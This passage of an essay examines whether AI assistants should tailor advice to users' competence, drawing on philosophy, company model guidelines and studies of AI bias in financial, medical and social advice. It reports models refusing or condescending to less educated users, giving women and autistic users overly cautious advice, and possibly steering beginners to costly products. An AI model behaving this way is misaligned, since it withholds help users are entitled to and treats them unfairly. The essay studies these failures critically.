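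The possibilists' two kinds of obligation suggest an honest alternative, which is to tell savers that the five-fund mix is better if they will rebalance it every year and the target-date fund is better if they won't. Actualists and possibilists can both accept this. It wouldn't help with Feldman's child, who does the opposite of whatever the adviser says, but few users behave that way. Conditional advice also lets savers predict their own behavior, since they usually have more evidence about it than the adviser does. The adviser can still say which case seems to apply, especially if the saver has forgotten to rebalance three years in a row.

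### Will not and cannot yet

Unlike Procrastinate, who could do better but won't, a beginner often can't do better yet. The encyclopedia notes that a person may also fail through ignorance, lack of dexterity or inability to grasp a later step, but it concentrates on flawed character because that is where actualists and possibilists disagree most. The complaint that actualism excuses bad behavior has little force when an adviser plans around a lack of skill, since someone newly diagnosed with diabetes who miscounts the carbohydrates in a bowl of rice isn't dodging a duty.

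Smith distinguished two senses of ability. In the looser sense, a person can do something if a series of steps leads to it and they will be able to take each step when they reach it. In the stricter sense, they can do it only if wanting to do it now would be enough. The newly diagnosed patient can't reliably count carbohydrates tonight, however much they want to. But they can take a class, weigh their food for a few weeks and then start counting. A possibilist adviser could therefore recommend the class, but has no reason to recommend that the patient rely on counting tonight.

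An actualist adviser may recommend the class too, if the patient is likely to finish it. A case called Apathetic Andy shows why. Andy can spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and either way he is able to give his spare money to charity tomorrow. Possibilists have to permit the games, because playing them is compatible with the best outcome. But Andy will give the money only if he reads Singer first, so actualists tell him to read. Similarly, an adviser who plans for what beginners will really do has a strong reason to recommend whatever would make them more capable.

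Some beginners resemble Procrastinate. The saver who forgets to rebalance could do it in ten minutes, so a class won't help. *Securitist* philosophers, such as Douglas Portmore, would ask what the saver can ensure now. If the saver can set up automatic rebalancing today, their later forgetfulness is no longer a reason to avoid the five-fund mix. If they can't, the target-date fund is the safer recommendation. An assistant should therefore try to find out why a user is likely to fail. It should offer teaching or help if the user lacks skill, and suggest automation or a plan that needs less follow-through if the user is unlikely to keep up with the work.

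Procrastinate's failure also harms someone else, whereas savers mostly harm themselves. Christopher Woodard's example of Smith, who is afraid of flying, is closer to ordinary advice. Smith would do best to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she buys the ticket, she won't board. Woodard finds it hard to believe that this fact is irrelevant to whether she should buy the ticket. Zimmerman replies that what matters is what Smith can control, and she can control whether she boards. Philosophers' intuitions about such cases are mixed, but "buy the ticket" seems like poor advice to Smith unless it comes with some help for her fear.

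### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a guideline headed "Avoid being condescending or patronizing", which tells the assistant to help "without over-explaining or diagnosing". The example is trivial: when a user says Massachusetts is their favorite state, the assistant should not point out that it is technically a commonwealth. OpenAI also lets users easily override as many of its instructions as possible, partly to "avoid being paternalistic".

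But OpenAI also wants the assistant to steer people a little. In one example, a user asks whether to buy Acme stock. In the answer OpenAI approves, the assistant declines to give direct financial advice but notes that broad index funds serve most people's goals better than individual stocks. It also offers to look up analysts' reports and make the case for and against Acme. OpenAI marks an answer as a violation if it only says the assistant isn't a licensed adviser and lists things to consider.

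The Acme answer gives every user the same general judgment, whatever their competence, and users can still go on to discuss the stock. A professional investor loses a few seconds, and a beginner may avoid a bad purchase, which is close to what Camerer and colleagues proposed. OpenAI is stricter when a user asks whether to break up with a boyfriend. The assistant should then help the user think, and a plain "yes" is a violation. This difference is reasonable, because evidence about other investors bears on whether to buy a stock, while the decision to leave someone depends mostly on the user's own feelings.

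OpenAI's guidance on conflicts with a user's long-term goals is close to Mill's advice about the risky bridge. In its example, a user wants help writing a resignation letter and quitting tomorrow, but has said that saving for a home is a top priority. The assistant should mention the conflict before it drafts anything. Once the user understands the concern, it "should respect the user's decision".

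OpenAI updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026. The *Model Release Notes* list changes to the guidance on teenagers and on false premises, a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and some small edits. They list no change on condescension or financial advice. The Model Spec describes intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledged in the October 2025 version that its models didn't yet fully follow it.

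In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to give advice that treats users as intelligent adults and to avoid condescension about people's ability to handle information or make their own decisions. When a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude may express concern but should generally favor the user's autonomy. Both companies' principles leave room for recommending a simpler plan to a user who seems unskilled, as long as the assistant is open about what it is doing.

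### Telling users that a plan is hard

The best argument against steering beginners is the scale at which an AI assistant can do it. A human adviser who underestimates a client affects one person, who can argue back or find someone else. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users can repeat the same assumption in every conversation, and few users will see the advice that others got. If it keeps recommending the simple option to beginners, fewer of them will take on harder projects they might have learned from, and they won't know why. Each recommendation may be harmless by itself, but together they could narrow what a large part of the public tries to do, and they could affect some groups more than others.

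The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that withholding advice also fails the beginner. Suppose an assistant describes the hosted service and the custom shop evenly but doesn't say that it thinks the potter will probably be unable to repair the log-in code. The potter asked for advice, and that belief may be the most useful part of it. Withholding it doesn't respect the potter's autonomy, because the potter then chooses without information that could change the decision. OpenAI calls it "lying by omission" when an assistant deliberately withholds information that would materially change a user's understanding, and lists "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints" among the ways an assistant can steer people. An assistant that leaves out the difficulty of the custom shop in order to seem respectful is lying by omission in this sense, just as it would be if it left out the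 custom shop itself.

The assistant can usually make the point by describing the plan instead of the person. It can say that a custom shop needs someone who can find and close a security hole within hours, and ask the potter who that would be. The same sentence is true and useful for the engineer, so it isn't condescending to either of them. But if the potter asks directly, "Could I do this myself?", the assistant should say that it doubts it, explain why, and help with whichever shop the potter chooses, as long as the customers' data is safe.

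## Is it fair to give people different recommendations by competence?

Defenders of uniform advice rely on a principle of fairness, usually traced to Aristotle, that like cases should be treated alike. But the principle also allows different treatment where there is a relevant difference, and people who favor tailoring think ability is one. A doctor who prescribes the same drug to everyone with an infection, for example, is unfair to the patients who are allergic to it.

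Most people accept both ideas, so they mainly disagree about whether competence is relevant to a particular recommendation and whether the assistant is really responding to competence. Often the assistant is responding to something that tends to go with competence, because it can rarely observe competence directly.

### How competence becomes a stand-in

Suppose two equally skilled engineers ask about the web shop. One grew up speaking English, and the other learned it at thirty and makes mistakes. An assistant that judges competence by writing style may recommend the custom shop to the first and the hosted service to the second, sorting them by language without being told to. Education can affect the recommendation in the same way through vocabulary, age through a remark about not being good with apps, and gender through subjects that women mention more often. In US law, a rule that is neutral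 on its face but harder on one group has a *disparate impact*. Such a rule can be lawful if there is a good enough reason for it, and an assistant should meet roughly the same standard.

Early models failed that standard badly. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short description of the user. On a test of common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the user had little formal education or wasn't a native English speaker. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time for less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. It told some of them that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", but answered it correctly for other people. The right answer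 was the same for everyone, so differences in competence couldn't justify the errors or refusals. The descriptions were crude and may have exaggerated the effect, and these models are long out of date.

### Prompts that led to less wealth

The most detailed newer evidence is about savings. For *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to an AI system and ask it how much to spend over the coming year and how to divide their savings between stocks and safer options. The researchers kept 952 sets of prompts and simulated 1,000 people who followed the advice for life. Each simulated person started at 22 with no wealth and went through the same steps every year.

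1. The simulation picked a prompt by a real respondent of similar age, income and employment, and replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
2. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered in 200 words or fewer.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, turned the answer into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest.
4. An economic model based on US data determined pay, job losses and market returns, which set the person's finances for the next year.

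The researchers then repeated the simulation with prompts from one group at a time. They kept the job losses and market returns the same, so any difference came from the prompts and the answers to them.

| Prompts from | Compared with | Average wealth at 60 | Average share in stocks, ages 22 to 60 | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five questions on finance | People who missed none | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.64 points lower | Higher |
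| Women | Men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.94 points lower | Almost the same |
| People who hadn't recently used AI for financial advice | People who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | Almost the same | 4.3% lower |

Most of the less literate group had missed only one question, so it wasn't a group of beginners. No one actually lost money, either. Following GPT-5.2's advice would have moved most respondents closer to what economists recommend, so the groups that came out worst in these comparisons might still benefit from it. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice on average, but the published comparisons between groups use GPT-5.2.

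Less literate users said less about their finances and so got less personalized advice, according to *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice* (Blumberg, 2026). An assistant may be able to easily fix part of this literacy gap by asking everyone for the same facts when they are missing. That probably wouldn't close the gender gap, because women's prompts were slightly longer than men's and mentioned dollar amounts about as often.

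### Two-thirds wording, one-third label

To find out why women got different advice, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each. They measured how much GPT-5.2's advice changed the share of savings in broad stock funds in a single year. Among prompts with the same label, those written by women led to a share 0.96 percentage points lower than those written by men. When the wording was the same, adding "I am a woman" led to a share 0.54 points lower than adding "I am a man". Wording accounts for about two-thirds of the combined 1.50-point difference, and the label for the other third.

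In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey applies this split to the wealth gap, but the experiment measured only one year's change in stock share, so it can't show that the label accounts for $20,000 of the $60,000.

The part due to wording is easier to defend than the part due to the label, because nothing else about the request changed when the label did. Women wrote more about debt and safe places to keep money, and men more about stocks and strategy. Anyone with expensive debts should get different advice. But a person who mentions the grocery bill hasn't said they want fewer stocks, and an assistant that infers this should check it.

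Labels for race had no clear effect. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that developers may guard more strictly against treating races differently, but they point out that such safeguards would catch an explicit statement like "I am Black." A name or dialect might still make a difference.

### Suitable caution or a worse plan?

A plan that produces less wealth on average isn't necessarily worse. Stocks usually earn more than bonds over decades but can lose far more in a bad year, so someone with an insecure job or a strong dislike of losses should hold fewer of them. Choukhmane told Vereckey that not all variation in advice is a problem, since men and women differ in life expectancy and income risk.

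Life expectancy doesn't explain this gap well, though. Women live longer on average and need their savings to last longer, yet GPT-5.2 didn't advise them to save noticeably more. Women may also be more risk-averse on average, but gender is a very rough guide to how one person feels about losses. The assistant could instead ask a woman what she would do if her savings fell by a third.

The economists' own model of ideal saving gives some reason to think the plan was worse for younger women. In that model, people with jobs hold 86% of their savings in stocks in their twenties and 97% in their thirties. GPT-5.2's advice led to only 45% and 69%, so cutting young women's stocks further moves them away from the model's ideal. By their fifties, the two shares are nearly equal, at 67% and 66%. But the ideal share depends on the model's assumptions. For example, if pay tends to fall when the stock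 market does, young people should hold a smaller share in stocks than this model suggests.

GPT-5.2 gave women and less literate users more cautious plans rather than simpler ones. Putting 62% of savings in a stock fund takes as many steps as putting 65% there, so simplicity can't explain the gap. The female label reduced only the broad funds, which are the easiest stocks to own, and left individual stocks and crypto unchanged. If GPT-5.2 had been protecting women from plans they might mismanage, it should have reduced the individual stocks and crypto. The less literate group also lost wealth mainly through a lower share of stocks.

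A later audit, *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), found less bias. GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each chose a conservative, balanced or aggressive portfolio for the same 1,000 invented investors. Risk tolerance and time horizon affected their choices most. Gender and ethnicity had no significant effect, though age affected all three models' choices and marital status affected GPT 5.5's. Age is often a legitimate reason for different advice, but it's harder to see why marriage alone should be. A choice among three portfolios may be too coarse to reveal a difference of half a percentage point, and because the researchers wrote every profile, the audit couldn't detect differences that arise from how people describe themselves. The models also differed from each other in how much risk they recommended, so a client's choice of assistant may affect the advice more than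 their gender does.

### How patients write

In medicine, an assistant's reaction to style could affect whether a patient sees a doctor. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical facts. Some changes represented particular groups. For example, typing errors and extra spaces represented people with limited English or little experience of technology. Zewe reports in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* that the changes made the four models tested 7% to 9% more likely to suggest managing the problem at home. Slang and dramatic language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients, even when the researchers removed all mention of gender.

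A follow-up paper, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared five models with ten physicians in judging whether patients could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original messages, slightly more often than the physicians at 90.5%. When the same messages had a more colorful tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points. In cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the rewording, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points on average and that of two other models fell by 13 or more.

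The models in the earlier study sent too many people home, while most of those in the follow-up recommended too much care. Either mistake can harm patients, and in both studies the advice depended partly on tone.

In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) retold 1,000 medical exam cases in the voices of a clinician, a patient under financial strain, and a patient who talks about family and tradition. Twelve small open models were right 63.5% of the time on the clinician's version, but 54.6% and 53.1% on the two patients' versions. In one case, a patient with dementia said they did not see "phantoms or spirits", and most models chose a disease known for causing hallucinations. The patients' versions were also more than twice as long and often added details, so style may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy.

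Telling the models to ignore how the patient spoke narrowed the gap slightly, but only because answers to the clinician's version got worse. Having each model rewrite the patient's account as a clinical summary and then answer from that summary halved the gap and raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points. The summaries sometimes included plausible but invented details, so patients should have a chance to check them.

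All three studies used models well behind today's best. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that the form of a question still affected models from early 2026. Changing the format lowered Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy in judging urgency by about 9 points, but made almost no difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro's. That study didn't test typing errors or slang, so it's unclear how much those still matter.

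### When users say who they are

Users sometimes mention a personal characteristic in the hope of getting better advice. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a study led by Caleb Wohn at Virginia Tech, examined how AI advice changes when users disclose that they are autistic. The researchers gave six models hundreds of everyday dilemmas with two possible actions, and collected 345,000 responses. Petrova (2026) reports in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* that one model recommended declining a social invitation nearly 75% of the time when the user mentioned an autism diagnosis, and about 15% of the time otherwise. Another advised against romance in nearly 70% of dating scenarios after the disclosure.

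Of eleven autistic adults who saw the results, some found the advice patronizing and others felt that it protected them from exhaustion. Both reactions make sense, because a diagnosis is a poor guide to whether a particular person enjoys parties. The models also changed their advice when a prompt directly described a trait, such as poor social skills. An assistant could therefore ask whether loud gatherings tire the user and base its advice on the answer, instead of guessing from the diagnosis. The models tested were older and smaller, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and had to choose between two actions, so they could not suggest going for an hour and then leaving.

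### Whom does tailoring serve?

So far the unfairness has been accidental. But an assistant that can tell who is a beginner could also exploit beginners deliberately, since they are the least likely to notice a bad deal. Research on human financial advisers has concentrated on conflicts of interest, according to *Demand-Side and Supply-Side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024). In one well-known study, *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2017), people posing as customers visited life-insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended policies that paid them high commissions, even when a cheaper combination of plain insurance and separate savings would have served the customer better. They also tended to go along with uninformed customers' mistaken beliefs rather than correct them.

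AI advisers may face similar pressure. In the savings study, GPT-5.2 mentioned Vanguard products in about 7% of its answers, though respondents rarely named a specific product. De Silva told Blumberg that recommending such index funds is reasonable, but that developers may have an incentive to steer people toward certain products.

An AI adviser could use simplicity as an excuse to give beginners worse recommendations. Suppose it recommends that beginners buy a target-date fund that charges 1% a year, when a similar fund charges 0.1%. If both earn 5% a year before fees, $10,000 grows over thirty years to about $32,400 in the expensive fund and $42,000 in the cheaper one. The funds are equally simple, so a beginner's inexperience justifies recommending a target-date fund, but not the expensive one.

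### Uniform advice has unequal results too

People who favor tailoring can reply that identical advice isn't neutral. In Kenya, the same assistant seems to have helped stronger business owners and hurt weaker ones. In the payoff model, recommending the complex strategy to everyone leaves experts 48 points ahead of beginners. Perfect tailoring reduces the gap to 32 points by raising beginners' scores. Recommending the simple strategy to everyone closes the gap, but only by lowering experts' scores, since beginners do no better than with tailoring.

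Someone who objects to tailoring because it leaves experts ahead would have to prefer a policy that helps no beginner. That seems hard to defend when one person's savings plan doesn't reduce anyone else's savings. But this argument supports only tailoring that actually fits people's abilities. It doesn't justify recommending a lower stock share to women or giving a different diagnosis to patients who mention spirits.

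### When is a different recommendation justified?

An assistant should tailor a recommendation to a user's competence only if competence matters to the choice, the assistant judges it accurately across groups, the tailoring benefits the user, and the judgment can be corrected.

A difference in competence is relevant if the assistant can name a step in the plan that the user would probably get wrong. Having to find and close a security hole is a reason to recommend the hosted service to the potter. The potter's spelling is not a reason to recommend it, and neither is a diagnosis, age or gender when the assistant could ask about the ability itself.

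The assistant should judge competence accurately within each group, because a good average can hide a bad result for a minority. Suppose five experts in six are native speakers of the assistant's language, and it recognizes 95% of them as experts but only 65% of the others. Overall, it is right about 90% of experts. In the payoff model, an expert who gets the simple strategy loses 32 points, so native speakers lose an average of 1.6 points and the others lose 11.2. If the assistant can't reduce that difference, it should use better evidence, such as a short task, or stop tailoring that recommendation by competence.

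A different recommendation should benefit the person who receives it. A patient who keeps having low blood sugar and switches to set insulin doses is likely to be safer. A young woman with a secure job and no special fear of losses gains nothing obvious from a smaller stock fund, since she could have managed the larger one just as easily. Advantages to the provider, such as fewer complaints, don't count as a benefit to her.

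Finally, users need to know what the assistant has assumed about them and be able to change it. One participant in the autism study asked for this: "I want to have control over how my identity is used." Such control works for assumptions that users can see, but not for small biases spread over many answers. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent GPT-5.2 the same prompt five times, the recommended stock share typically varied with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about twelve times the half-point effect of the female label, so a woman could not notice the bias in her own advice. With that much variation, an auditor would need roughly 2,000 answers with each label to detect the effect reliably, so developers have to look for such biases themselves or let outsiders do it.

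## How can an assistant tailor a strategy and leave the choice open?

Suppose the potter writes to an assistant, "I make mugs by hand and want to sell them online. How should I set up a shop?" The engineer could send the same message. The assistant can respond in at least four ways, which differ in how much the user learns about the option it doesn't recommend.

### Four answers to one request

With *silent tailoring*, the assistant guesses how competent the user is and recommends one strategy, without mentioning the guess or any alternative. If it takes the user for a beginner, it might write:

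> Use a hosted shop service. It handles log-in, payments and customer data for a monthly fee. Add photos and prices for ten mugs, place a test order yourself, then publish the shop.

This answer is quick to read, and it's good advice for a potter who only wants to sell mugs. But it doesn't mention that customers could design their own mugs, which the potter might want to know. A wrong guess about the user also goes unnoticed. If the design feature would add $1,500 a year in profit, an engineer who gets this answer by mistake misses out on about $1,660 a year on average and has no reason to ask again.

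The assistant can instead recommend the simple strategy by default, but name the complex one and state its demands:

> I'd start with a hosted shop service, which handles log-in, payments and customer data for a monthly fee. It won't let customers design their own mugs. A custom shop would, but someone has to install security updates, keep backups and fix a broken log-in within hours. If you have someone for that, I can plan the custom shop instead.

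That takes about seven seconds longer to read. The engineer has to send one more message to get the custom shop, and an overconfident potter may send it too.

Or the assistant can ask before it recommends anything:

> Do you want anything a standard shop can't do, such as letting customers design their own mugs? If so, who would fix log-in if it broke on a Saturday?

An assistant can ask users what they want. Someone who wants an ordinary shop can then say so, and the assistant never has to judge their skill. Asking is worth the delay only if the reply could change the recommendation. Some users will leave if the question comes before any advice, but the assistant can avoid that by giving the simple answer first and then asking.

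Finally, a *staged plan* starts with the simple strategy and says what the user must show or learn before going further:

> I suggest opening a hosted shop this week. Once it has sold a few dozen mugs, I can help you build a mug-design tool that links to the shop and stores no customer data. Before you move log-in or payments to your own server, you should be able to restore a test shop from a backup and spot an unsafe repair. I can set you drills for both. You can skip ahead if you've done this before.

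Only this answer shows the potter how to become capable of running a custom shop. The last sentence is for the engineer, who would find the stages tiresome.

| Procedure | Words in the sample answer | Delay | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent tailoring | 32 | None | Nobody notices a wrong guess |
| Simple default, alternative named | 60 | One more message for those who want the custom shop | An overconfident beginner asks for it |
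| Question first | 29, plus the advice | One more message for everyone | The user leaves, or answers inaccurately |
| Staged plan | 75 | None for the first stage, perhaps a year for the last | The user stays at a stage they have outgrown |

For most requests, it seems best to recommend one strategy and name the alternative, because a user the assistant has misjudged can then correct it in one message instead of following the wrong strategy for years. Asking about the user's experience first is better when even the simple strategy is hard to undo, as when someone is about to sell a fund and owe tax on the gain. A staged plan, which starts simple and changes as the user learns, suits people whose skill is likely to grow, such as someone newly diagnosed with diabetes. Tailoring the advice without telling the user is easiest to defend when the options barely differ.

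### How people respond to adapted help

Researchers have mostly tested adapting explanations and forms of help, rather than strategies. Their results are still relevant to what happens when an assistant adjusts to people without consulting them.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, gave 16 users of a business software platform two ten-minute exams of eight questions each. In one exam, people could consult the platform's standard AI assistant. In the other, the assistant adapted its answers to their expertise, which the researchers estimated from each person's job and experience. Novices got longer explanations with steps and examples, while experts got short, technical ones. Three experts never used the assistant, so the researchers analyzed the other 13 people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions where people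 used the assistant.

| Users | Standard assistant | Adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (5) | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| Intermediate (4) | 56.3 | 51.3 |
| Experts (4) | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| All | 58.1 | 62.0 |

These differences are too small to mean much. The five novices together gained at most about three correct answers, and the four intermediate users together lost at most two.

The adapted assistant also had mixed effects on how hard the exam felt. People reported slightly less effort and time pressure, but more mental demand and frustration, perhaps because novices had to wait for long answers and read them against the clock. When four novices later compared pairs of answers with no time limit, they found the adapted answer more helpful 79% of the time and easier to understand 86%. So the same person may want a short answer during an exam and a long one afterward, and the assistant can't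 tell which from their expertise. Li and colleagues therefore want users to be able to adjust the answers, for instance by choosing the length.

An assistant can also misjudge users' expertise if it guesses from their questions. Many novices in the exam copied its wording, so their questions were longer than the experts' (20 words on average against 11) and contained more jargon. An assistant could have mistaken these novices for experts and given them the terse answers meant for experts.

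In *I don't know anything about laptops!* (Schott, Hienert and colleagues, 2026), 251 people told an automated adviser what they would use a laptop for, and it recommended specifications such as 8 to 16 GB of memory. The recommendation depended on the intended use, not on the person's knowledge. The researchers randomly varied whether the numbers came alone, with a label such as "mid-range", with a sentence about what the part does, or with both.

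Self-described novices rated the amount of information at 3.91 out of 5 when the numbers came with both labels and explanations, compared with 3.10 for bare numbers and 2.67 for numbers with labels alone. They also felt they had learned more from the versions with explanations, though nobody tested whether they had. Experts' ratings didn't differ clearly between versions, though their average was highest with both additions. The engineer is therefore unlikely to mind a sentence about backups and repairs.

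In reply to an open question, 14% of novices and 17% of experts asked for several options to compare. One novice wanted more options from the adviser, Cleo, "not just what Cleo thinks is the best option". Schott and colleagues recommend one version of the adviser for everyone, with explanations and options, tailored to what the person plans to do with the laptop.

Silent adaptation can improve decisions, however. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had people choose the better of two exercise programs for invented clients. For each decision, a system picked one of four kinds of help: none, a recommendation with a reason, the reason alone, or a button that revealed both. It took into account how well the person had done so far and their *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys thinking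 hard. The researchers trained the system on 142 people's decisions, using the reward

(1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later without help.

Setting λ (lambda) to 0 aims only at good decisions, and setting it to 1 aims only at learning.

In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the version trained for good decisions led to more correct choices than any other kind of support, including always showing a recommendation and a reason. Teaching people was harder. The version trained for learning did better than the decision-trained version only in the first experiment, and only among people with a low need for cognition. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, presented the work in August 2026 as a possible remedy for over-reliance on AI. But the researchers told the system whether each recommendation was right, information a real assistant lacks, so it could hold back the wrong ones.

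Buçinca and colleagues also found that people with a low need for cognition seldom pressed the button for help, while those with a high need were more than twice as likely to press it. An assistant that puts the custom shop behind a "more options" button might therefore show it mainly to people who enjoy thinking, whether or not they could run such a shop. The assistant should instead name the option in its answer.

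### Does simple advice keep beginners from learning?

After five years with a hosted service, a potter may be no better at running a custom shop. In the earlier example, with a $1,500 design feature and a 70% chance of avoiding a serious failure, a custom shop leaves the potter $470 a year worse off than the hosted service. If a year of learning raised that chance to 90%, the custom shop would leave the potter $1,110 a year better off.

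| The potter's path | Average gain over five years |
|---|---|
| Hosted service throughout | $0 |
| Custom shop at once, learning from running it | $3,970 |
| Hosted service for a year while learning, then custom shop | $4,440 |

Starting simple gives the best result only if the potter learns as much in the first year as they would from running a custom shop. If the potter learns nothing about security that year and so stays with the hosted service, simple advice costs nearly $4,000. These figures again leave out harm to customers.

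What the potter does during the simple stage therefore matters a lot, and experiments suggest that people learn less when AI does the work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most when supervising an agent.

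The group with AI scored lower at every level of programming experience. It finished about two minutes sooner on average, though that difference could be chance. Everyone with AI completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant in six ways.

| What people did | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
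| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had AI find errors and check code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People chose these approaches themselves, so more curious people may have both asked better questions and learned more. The groups are also tiny, and a quiz taken minutes later is weak evidence of lasting skill. Still, the seven who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the people without AI, so using an assistant doesn't necessarily prevent learning.

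Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested whether easier access to help reduces learning. Their 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order according to five rules. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without access to help, then alone again. A solved puzzle earned one point. Each request for help revealed the right place for one object and deducted either 0.1 or 0.18 points. Between the first and last phases, people without access to help improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those with the 0.18-point deduction and 1.32 for those with the 0.1-point deduction.

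The evidence for that difference is weak, since chance would produce one as large nearly one time in ten. All three groups were equally accurate at the end, though the cheap-help group was slower. The number of requests didn't predict how much someone improved, but the share of time they spent working alone before asking did. Each extra minute alone, out of 20, went with about 1.5% better accuracy and 2.5% faster answers. This is only a correlation, but it gives some support to letting learners attempt a step before showing them how to do it.

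Offering lessons to anyone who wants them may mostly help people who would learn anyway. Riedl and Bogert's *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) studied 52,000 people who played against programs on Lichess and could have AI review their finished games. Players who had more of their losses reviewed went on to play better. The gain disappeared once the researchers accounted for motivation, which they estimated indirectly, partly from when each player first used AI review. This method is debatable because a player who discovers the feature may also be getting keener on chess.

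Players asked for reviews of 21% of their wins but only 11% of their losses, and stronger players were more willing to review a loss. Each review was associated with a larger improvement among stronger players. That comparison doesn't correct for motivation, but the gap in skill could widen even if players learned nothing from the reviews. An assistant may therefore help beginners more by suggesting a particular exercise after a failure than by mentioning that lessons are available.

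None of these experiments compared a simple strategy with a complex one. They suggest that beginners lose a chance to learn when AI does the thinking for them, which can happen with either kind of strategy. A potter who has an agent build a custom shop may learn less than one who sets up a hosted shop and then writes a small design tool.

### Learning the skill or getting the job done

Many people don't want to learn, and an assistant shouldn't make them. A potter who only wants to sell mugs loses little by never understanding databases, and drills about backups would take time away from pottery. A trainee doctor loses much more by not learning medical skills. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) discusses "never-skilling" in medical education, in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never develop a skill.

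The same person may want to learn a task one day and just have it done on another. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) reports a survey in which 114 developers used AI to learn about new technologies and 113 used it to integrate them into their work. Those interviewed felt that using AI for integration could leave them with only a superficial understanding. An assistant can't infer a user's goal from their competence, but it can ask, "Do you want to learn to do this, or just have it done?" The question is easy to answer and doesn't imply that the user is incompetent.

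The assistant should change the plan as well as the explanation. If the potter wants to learn, they should write the design tool themselves, while the assistant answers questions about concepts and comments on each attempt. If the potter just wants the tool, the assistant should write it. Anthropic points to learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT, which users can choose when they want to understand the work. Such modes can be efficient. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* describes a trial in which students whose AI tutor left the reasoning steps to them learned more in less time than classmates in an active-learning classroom.

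However, people who just want the job done may still need to learn some things. A potter whose shop stores customers' addresses, and who has no one to look after it, must learn to tell when the shop is exposing those addresses, but can leave the rest to the agent.

### When to move to the next stage

Teaching methods that work well for novices can become useless or even harmful as those learners advance, and the reverse is also true: methods that suit advanced learners can fail novices. Psychologists call this the *expertise reversal effect*. *Rethinking pre-training* explains that advanced learners already have the relevant knowledge organized in memory, so detailed instruction gives them more to process without adding anything. In experiments described in *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning*, readers who knew little about a subject understood it more deeply from a fuller text,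 while knowledgeable readers did better with a sparser one.

Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a meta-analysis of the effect that covered 60 studies and almost 6,000 people. But *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* calls the findings contradictory, since worked examples have sometimes helped better-informed students more. Extra explanation didn't bother the laptop experts either, perhaps because they could skip a single sentence. A year of step-by-step instructions would be harder to ignore, so a staged plan should drop its guidance as the user improves.

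Length of experience is a poor guide to when that should happen. *Twelve Tips for Recognizing and Addressing the Adverse Effects of Medical Education* advises teachers to assess a trainee's stage of development rather than rely on their year of training. Work done with AI can also mislead. In the puzzle experiment, people later did worse alone than their results with AI suggested.

Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming-contest website with no enforced limits on AI, and checked who went on to two international competitions that ban it. The results fit the idea that people who use AI alongside practice are more likely to qualify for those competitions than people who use it in place of practice. People from both groups could submit equally good work on Codeforces.

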